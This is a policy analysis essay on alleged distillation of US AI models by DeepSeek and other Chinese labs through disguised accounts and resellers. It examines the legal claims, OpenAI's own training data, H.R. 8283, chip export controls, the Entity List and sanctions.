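CNAS notes that resellers who sell fraudulent credentials may be committing a crime in many jurisdictions, and that handling the payments could amount to money laundering. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for Microsoft-hosted OpenAI models. The service's customers had used them to make deepfake sexual images of people without their consent.

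That suit has limited relevance to distillation. It involved stolen credentials, while some transfer stations divide up subscriptions they have paid for, which breaks the provider's terms but isn't theft. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, so collecting any award would be difficult. DeepSeek also wouldn't be responsible for a reseller's crimes just because its employees were customers. A prosecutor would need evidence of what those employees knew.

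The claims against DeepSeek itself would therefore depend heavily on how it got the answers, even if it used them the same way in each case. This table gives a rough assessment.

| How DeepSeek got the answers | Contract claim | Fraud or computer-fraud claim |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's account, opened abroad under a real name | Fairly good | Weak |
| A false account, opened after a ban | Fairly good | The most promising |
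| Access through a transfer station | Doubtful | Depends on what DeepSeek knew |
| Other customers' logs, bought from a reseller | Weak | Weak, unless DeepSeek knew of a fraud |
| ChatGPT text on public web pages | None | None |

The memo's allegation about disguised access best fits the second or third row.

### No lawsuits or charges so far

No US lab appears to have sued a developer over distillation, and no prosecutor appears to have charged one. *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported in late July that none of these theories had been tested in court. In June, the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler told The New York Times that it was "not clear" whether distillation was illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

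Two court cases came close to testing whether distillation is illegal. Sokhansanj mentions a lawsuit that included a trade-secret claim over jailbreaking, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits. In January 2026, a court convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage for taking confidential information, much of it about AI chips, while working at Google. Toner described Ding as the first person convicted on AI-related economic espionage charges. Unlike a distiller, who only sends prompts, Ding took internal files.

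The lack of lawsuits is only weak evidence that the claims are bad. OpenAI might win and still be unable to enforce a judgment in China. A suit could force it to reveal how it detects distillers, and DeepSeek's lawyers might ask awkward questions about OpenAI's own training data. A defeat would also show every other competitor that the ban in OpenAI's terms was unenforceable. The US government has options, such as sanctions, that don't require a court to settle these questions.

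### OpenAI's own training data

Critics accused OpenAI of hypocrisy as soon as it complained about DeepSeek. In January 2025, Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* noted that OpenAI had said it was "impossible" to build leading models without copyrighted work.

The charge of inconsistency is serious. OpenAI trained its models on writers' and publishers' work without permission, and some of them are suing it. It defends this training as fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that AI companies regard learning from others as "a perfectly fair use of other people's copyrighted work". DeepSeek's alleged training looks milder by this standard, because a chatbot's answers probably aren't protected by copyright, while newspaper articles clearly are. DeepSeek's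 employees, or the resellers they used, would also normally have paid something for access. If OpenAI may train on articles without permission, it is hard to see why DeepSeek's training on a chatbot's answers should count as theft.

OpenAI can't easily resolve the inconsistency by saying that DeepSeek is a competitor, because publishers also complain that chatbots trained on their work compete with them. Henderson and Lemley write that AI companies trained on content they scraped from others and now want to stop the same thing from happening to them.

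The US government has a similar problem. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department supported OpenAI in its copyright dispute with The New York Times over the use of millions of news articles (ABC News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). The department told the judge that requiring paid licences would put US AI companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, 2026). In the September advisory a week later, the agencies accused Chinese companies of "malicious" distillation but acknowledged that distillation is often legitimate. Klaassen (*The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, 2026) argued that Washington can't consistently hold both positions. Poor coordination may partly explain the inconsistency, since the Justice Department's filing reportedly surprised key agencies (Fischer and Flynn, *Scoop*, 2026).

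### Can OpenAI answer the charge?

OpenAI can argue that its customers promise not to build competing models, while most writers never had any agreement with OpenAI. DeepSeek's employees could therefore have wronged OpenAI even if nobody owns the models' answers. But websites have terms too. Henderson and Lemley mention an allegation that OpenAI trained on content from Google's YouTube, whose terms restrict automated collection. If the allegation is true, OpenAI is asking DeepSeek to respect a kind of rule that OpenAI itself ignored.

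A better answer is that OpenAI can consistently defend its own training while objecting to the alleged use of disguised accounts. Lying about your identity to get access is wrong whatever you think about copyright. A court can also approve of the learning while condemning how a company got its material, and something like this happened to Anthropic. A judge held in 2025 that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026).

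This covers only part of OpenAI's complaint. Its terms also forbid a customer in London who signs up under their own name from training a competing model on its outputs. That customer hasn't deceived OpenAI, so it would need another reason to object.

National security could be a reason to treat DeepSeek differently from that customer. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to Chinese buyers who are willing to pay for them, without accusing those buyers of theft. It can also consistently favour a broad right to learn from published work and want to keep American capabilities from a strategic competitor. This complaint is different from the one about free-riding, because it would apply just as much if DeepSeek had asked permission and paid in full. Its strength depends on how much distillation adds to DeepSeek's abilities.

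Sokhansanj argues that security concerns justify better protection against fraudulent access, but not new ownership rights over outputs. Such rights would also restrict American competitors, and AI developers have benefited from open-source software and published research. This seems right. OpenAI has a fair complaint about disguised accounts, but its language about "free-riding" and "appropriating" American innovation makes it look hypocritical, because many writers could say the same about OpenAI.

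### American products built on Chinese models

American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. In July, Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers were building products on Chinese open models. A week later, Beijing accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

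This is good evidence that ideas and technology move in both directions, but building on an open-weight model is very different from what the memo alleges. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that permits commercial use and distillation, so an American start-up has permission to use it and no reason to hide its identity. Some open-weight licences impose conditions, but Henderson and Lemley's doubts about copyright apply to those too, so a Chinese developer might also struggle to enforce its terms against an American company.

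According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged at the 2026 *Musk v. Altman* trial that his US company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, adding that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". This is closer to the training that OpenAI attributes to DeepSeek than building on an open-weight model is. Sokhansanj's summary of the testimony doesn't mention false accounts or hidden locations, the parts of the accusation against DeepSeek that would matter most in court.

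## What has Washington done since the memo, and would stronger measures work?

By early December 2026, US officials had publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation and complained to Beijing. They had not penalised the company for it, and Congress had not passed a law on the subject. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Washington to adopt both penalties and legislation in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

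| Date in 2026 | Step | What it requires | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Select Committee hearing and report | Nothing | Recommendations to Congress |
| 22 April | House Foreign Affairs Committee approves H.R. 8283 | Nothing unless it becomes law | Not yet law |
| 22 April | Senate Judiciary Committee hearing | Nothing | Testimony |
| 23 April | White House memorandum NSTM-4 | The administration promises to help companies and "explore" penalties | An advisory in September, but no penalties |
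| 24 April | State Department cable | US diplomats must warn other governments | China's embassy rejects the accusations |
| July | Talks in Chengdu | Nothing | No firm Chinese commitments |
| July | White House official accuses Moonshot | Nothing | A public accusation |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | Nothing | Advice for AI companies |
| 19 November | Commerce Department chip rule | Suppliers need licences for chips in some data centres | In force |

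### From the hearings to the September advisory

The memo's influence is clearest in the April hearings. Mahmood relied on it in his testimony to the House Select Committee on China, and Toner cited it to the Senate Judiciary Committee six days later. On the day of its hearing, the Select Committee also published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, a report on how China acquires chipmaking equipment and AI. Moolenaar said his committee had found that China was "deliberately trying to steal AI models, because it is behind us", according to the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*.

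The White House responded on 23 April, when its Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the office's director, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models. He said the administration would tell AI companies who was distilling their models and how, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* examines these four commitments.

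None of this requires AI companies to do anything, and the administration could meet the last commitment by holding a meeting. Uren (2026) wrote in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the plan resembled the ineffective measures the US used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. That criticism seems fair of the last commitment but a little harsh on the first, because intelligence agencies may be able to identify people whom a provider sees only as accounts behind a router.

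OpenAI got roughly what it asked for. In the memo, it recommended that government and industry work together on "norms and best practices", and the passages that reporters quoted contain no request for sanctions. But Kratsios seems to have relied more on Anthropic's evidence. He described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", which fits Anthropic's February report, while the news coverage of OpenAI's memo didn't include a number of accounts.

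On 24 April, the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies named in Anthropic's February report. It also sent a formal complaint to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander".

The warnings had no obvious effect on collection. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported in June began on the day the House committee voted on H.R. 8283 and continued for six weeks after NSTM-4. The operators had probably planned it earlier, but they evidently saw no need to stop.

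The July talks in Chengdu achieved little. Chinese regulators were reportedly open to acting against intellectual property theft, but it's unclear even under American law whether distillation amounts to theft.

Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reported that a top White House official had also accused Moonshot that month of covertly using Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. OpenAI wrote its memo before Fable existed, so the memo can't be the basis for this accusation. The US government had restricted exports of Fable until 30 June, about three weeks before the accusation, so Moonshot would have had to work very quickly or collect Fable's outputs before the restrictions began.

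In their September advisory, the three security agencies called the Chinese companies' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", as Kelley (2026) reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The advisory, which is based partly on industry disclosures, doesn't require anyone to act.

### What H.R. 8283 would do

The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it with Moolenaar on 15 April, the day before the Select Committee's hearing. A week later, the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously. The committee passed it in a package with bills on chipmaking equipment and whistleblower rewards, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control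 Legislation*.

As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another AI model. One of the following must also be true:

- The user gets round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographical limits.
- The user relies on false or unauthorised credentials.
- The user breaks terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

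DeepSeek's alleged conduct fits this definition easily, but so does much milder conduct. The bill's sanctions apply to an "entity of concern", which includes any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. A French start-up that openly trained a competing model on ChatGPT's answers would qualify, but an American one wouldn't. AI companies could also extend the law's reach by rewriting their terms of service.

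The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports stronger action but recommends changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. One sensible change would be to require deception as well as a breach of terms. The bill would then still cover the disguised accounts OpenAI described, without treating every contract dispute with a foreign customer as a national security threat.

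The definition of a "fraudulent account network provider" is broad too. It covers foreign resellers who knowingly help entities of concern reach models that location rules bar them from using. Everyone in China counts as an entity of concern, so a transfer station that sold only to students would qualify even if none of them trained a model. The definition exempts services that disguise people's locations so they can use the internet for free expression.

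The bill would give the State Department 180 days to determine who is distilling US models and who is supplying the accounts. The Commerce Department would have to report the findings to Congress within 210 days and update them every year for three years. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the assessment would be due on 29 June 2027. By comparison, the campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in July took two weeks.

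The slow process could still be useful. Just Security argues that the assessments would give the public a better record than the current one, which is mostly disclosures by the companies that say Chinese labs targeted them. The assessments must cover the attackers' methods, any material help from governments, and the strengths and weaknesses of ways to detect distillation. But the Commerce Department could put the evidence that identifies DeepSeek's employees in a classified annex, and outsiders would again be unable to check the conclusion.

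The bill's penalties are mostly optional. Officials would have to vote on adding the identified companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but could vote no. The president could freeze the companies' property but wouldn't have to. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provides the money.

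In June, Huizenga proposed attaching H.R. 8283 to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Legislators often attach smaller bills to it because Congress passes it every year. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips, but not H.R. 8283. They had not yet released the full defence package, so the proposal could still be in it.

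### Does distillation make chip controls less useful?

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips to limit the computing power of Chinese AI developers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to FDD, calls distillation a loophole in these controls because a Chinese company can copy abilities from a US model instead of training a model from scratch. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* similarly argues that distillation undercuts the controls "at the software layer".

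Uren, by contrast, considers chip restrictions the most effective tool the US has and was disappointed that NSTM-4 didn't mention strengthening them. He points out that DeepSeek tried and failed to train V4 on Huawei's chips, went back to Nvidia's, and released the model late. A Chinese technology blogger said V4 was limited to text because DeepSeek was short of computing power and cash. If distillation were a good substitute for chips, these shortages would have mattered less.

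CNAS adds that a developer needs computing power to train on distilled outputs and to run the finished model for its customers. Distillation can reduce how much training a developer has to do, but it doesn't help much with serving millions of people.

These arguments are compatible. Epoch AI guessed that distillation might make up for having several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, a ratio of roughly five to one. If a Chinese developer faced a similar disadvantage, distillation could weaken the controls considerably, but a tenfold disadvantage would probably still hold it back. This is only a rough guide, because national totals don't show how much computing power any one company has.

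The Commerce Department tightened the controls in November, as Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dille describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, so distillation doesn't seem to have been the reason for it.

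But the rule may offer evidence about distillation's limits. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips entirely. Anthropic and the US government have both accused Moonshot of extensive distillation. If the company still expects such a delay, it evidently doesn't think American models' answers can replace the chips.

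Congress may go further than the Commerce Department. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the three chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips, according to Faisal. The other two concern chipmaking machines and the tracking of exported chips. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

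Washington's policy on chips has been less consistent than its statements about distillation. In January, a month before OpenAI's memo, the administration relaxed its reviews of H200 sales to Chinese commercial buyers. Uren suggests that NSTM-4 may have omitted chips because President Trump was about to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping. An administration that wants to slow Chinese AI has little reason to object to distillation while making chips easier to buy, unless it expects to gain something else from the sales.

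### Clearer rules for sharing data

AI companies already share some warnings about distillation, though they worry about antitrust law and the privacy of customers' records. According to Just Security, narrow sharing of security data would probably be legal under existing antitrust law. But cautious company lawyers will still want to review each case, which is too slow when a reseller can replace its accounts within hours.

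The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance on sharing information, like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity. Congress could then protect this sharing by law. CNAS wants the guidance to cover the Stored Communications Act as well, at least for information that doesn't reveal what customers wrote. A bipartisan group in Congress has proposed the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would allow AI companies to share more information and coordinate their responses, according to Rep. George Whitesides' office (*Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*).

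The government also has information the companies lack. CNAS proposes that the NSA tell the companies who is behind anonymous accounts and which networks the resellers use. The NSA already does similar work with defence contractors, mostly without classified material. For more sensitive intelligence, the government could sponsor security clearances for a few staff at each large AI company.

This is the easiest proposal to support. It costs little, doesn't require a confrontation with China, and addresses a real weakness in the providers' defences. The main danger is that a mistake could spread. If one company wrongly flags a small start-up and the others act on the warning, the start-up could lose access to every leading US model at once. Any legal protection for sharing should require companies to check a warning before acting on it and to let customers appeal.

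Better information sharing would help providers find accounts sooner, but a banned customer could still return through another reseller. CNAS and Just Security therefore also want the government to penalise the companies involved.

### Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List

Under US export rules, the Entity List restricts what companies can supply to a listed business. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it is involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

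Just Security recommends that the government list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and normally refuse licences. This would override the more relaxed H200 policy for those companies. CNAS would use the list mainly against foreign resellers and routing services that carry distillation traffic. This would disrupt access more than Just Security's proposal, but put less pressure on the companies that benefit.

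Both face a gap in the law. The Commerce Department doesn't currently treat cloud computing or API answers as items subject to export controls, so a US company might still be allowed to process DeepSeek's prompts even if the department listed DeepSeek. CNAS thinks a listing would give providers a reason to screen their customers and would damage the listed company's reputation, but might not prohibit the service.

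The gap makes little difference to OpenAI, which already refuses to serve users in China and wants to keep competitors out. A legal ban would matter more to routing services and cloud platforms. They have had less reason to look for distillers, and penalties for serving DeepSeek would give them a reason to do so.

Zhipu's case suggests that the Entity List does little by itself. The Commerce Department added the company to the list in January 2025 over its role in China's military modernisation. If Anthropic is right about Zhipu's campaign in summer 2026, the listing didn't prevent it, though it might have made it harder.

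CNAS wants Congress to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies from accessing export-controlled American* describes the bill as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. CNAS reads it as covering API access to models too. Renting chips is quite different from using an API, because someone who asks Claude a question never controls the chip that produces the answer. The Commerce Department would probably need to write a separate rule for APIs, with exceptions to avoid cutting off ordinary users.

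Companies can also get around a listing. Just Security cites research by the risk intelligence company Kharon showing that listed Chinese technology companies had created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. A rule extending restrictions to majority-owned affiliates would make this harder, but the administration had suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

The biggest obstacle may be political. In mid-June, Reuters reported that the administration had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the list. According to Uren, it didn't go ahead because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A new law that lets officials list DeepSeek wouldn't change much if they already have that power and choose not to use it.

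### Emergency sanctions

CNAS and Just Security also want the president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The law lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and restrict transactions with the people or companies responsible. The president could therefore ban US companies from providing AI services to DeepSeek without waiting for Congress to close the Entity List's gap.

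Their plans begin with different targets:

| | CNAS | Just Security |
|---|---|---|
| First targets | Resellers and routing services | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
| Early restrictions on Chinese AI developers | A ban on US companies providing them with cloud or AI services | Entity List, then a ban on cloud computing for AI training |
| Individuals | No specific focus on researchers | Sanctions on executives, researchers and engineers involved |
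| Last resort | Full sanctions on the developers | Full sanctions on the developers |

Full sanctions would freeze a company's property within US jurisdiction and generally ban Americans from dealing with it. They would also cover any subsidiary at least half owned by sanctioned companies, which would address the evasion that Kharon found.

Just Security makes the strongest case for penalties. Chinese developers expect large benefits from distillation, and when a provider catches them, they lose some accounts and carry on. Better defences may make distillation harder, but developers still have little to lose by trying.

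Whether a threat changes this depends on how likely the company thinks the US is to carry it out. If distillation is worth $B$ to the company, sanctions would cost it $L$, and $p$ is the probability it assigns to sanctions, the threat outweighs the benefit only when

$$pL > B$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that distillation is worth $50 million to a company and sanctions would cost it $500 million. The threat of sanctions would deter the company only if it believed the chance of facing them was above 10%. A severe penalty may therefore not deter anyone if the government seems unwilling to use it.

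This is also a problem for H.R. 8283's optional sanctions. Just Security argues that the power to delay or withdraw them gives the president leverage, because a Chinese company can avoid punishment by stopping. That works if the company believes the president will eventually act, which DeepSeek had good reason to doubt after the administration held back the June listings.

Sanctions would also hurt some companies much more than others. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it does business in the United States, as Anthropic pointed out to lawmakers, so it has much to lose. DeepSeek's parent is a Chinese hedge fund, and DeepSeek gives its models away. DeepSeek would still suffer if other countries' banks and cloud companies stopped dealing with it, but sanctions are probably a weaker threat to it than to Alibaba.

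Sanctions against one developer can't easily take back what others have already learned from it. Just Security cites an analysis of how abilities spread through the Chinese industry as developers publish their methods and release open-weight models. A company that has never sent a prompt to ChatGPT could learn from DeepSeek's model, and sanctioning the company for that would be hard to justify.

China could also retaliate. American AI companies sell little there, but Beijing has already shown that it can restrict exports of critical minerals. The United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, so a dispute over distillation could be expensive for manufacturers outside the AI industry. Just Security recommends setting clear conditions for lifting each penalty to limit this risk. Those conditions would help if Beijing believed the dispute was about distillation, but they may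 be less persuasive alongside new limits on chips.

Stronger measures would also burden some American companies. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees criticised US businesses, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, for adopting Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

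The chairmen treated US companies' dependence on Chinese models as a security problem, but it also makes sanctions harder to use. Full sanctions could disrupt payments, hosting and licensing for US companies that build on a sanctioned developer's models. Just Security suggests transition periods and general licences to reduce the disruption. The more American companies depend on these models, the more exceptions they will need, and the less the sanctions will hurt the Chinese developer.

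CNAS's plan to start with resellers seems better for this reason. American businesses have little legitimate need for a service that sells fraudulent access to Claude, so sanctioning one would cause them less trouble. But the plan would work only if sanctions could keep resellers out of business, which bans have so far failed to do.

### Identity checks and resellers who adapt

Stricter identity checks would make it harder to open false accounts. CNAS wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to advise smaller AI companies on checking business customers, without publishing details that would help distillers. It would also consider listing foreign routing services that carry distillation traffic and don't check their customers properly.

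Toner's warning about side effects applies here, because honest customers would face the same checks, while resellers already sell accounts that have passed them.

Uren concludes that government efforts to disrupt this market will have limited impact because it is too profitable and has too many participants. He expects the resellers to adjust to anything short of an outright ban.

An AI company could easily afford to distill a model like o1 even if enforcement made resellers five times as expensive. At OpenAI's original price for o1, enough output to match R1's fine-tuning set would have cost about $258,000. At the common reseller rate of 14 cents on the dollar, it would cost about $36,000. At five times that rate, it would cost about $181,000.

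Price increases would matter more for a much larger campaign. Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek in July 2026 imply at least 121 billion tokens at Lambert's rate. At the same prices, these would cost about $1 million through a reseller now and $5.1 million after a fivefold increase. The real amounts would differ, because AI companies charge less for input than for output, and both prices have changed since o1. But a fivefold increase could at least make a company more selective about what it collected.

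Students and hobbyists would give up long before DeepSeek did. That would be a loss to them, but it might help providers. Distillers hide their requests among those of ordinary customers, so large campaigns would be easier to detect if most of that ordinary traffic disappeared.

The US briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models that came close to a complete ban. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation of the models, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using them. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, he expected that Chinese resellers were already looking for access.
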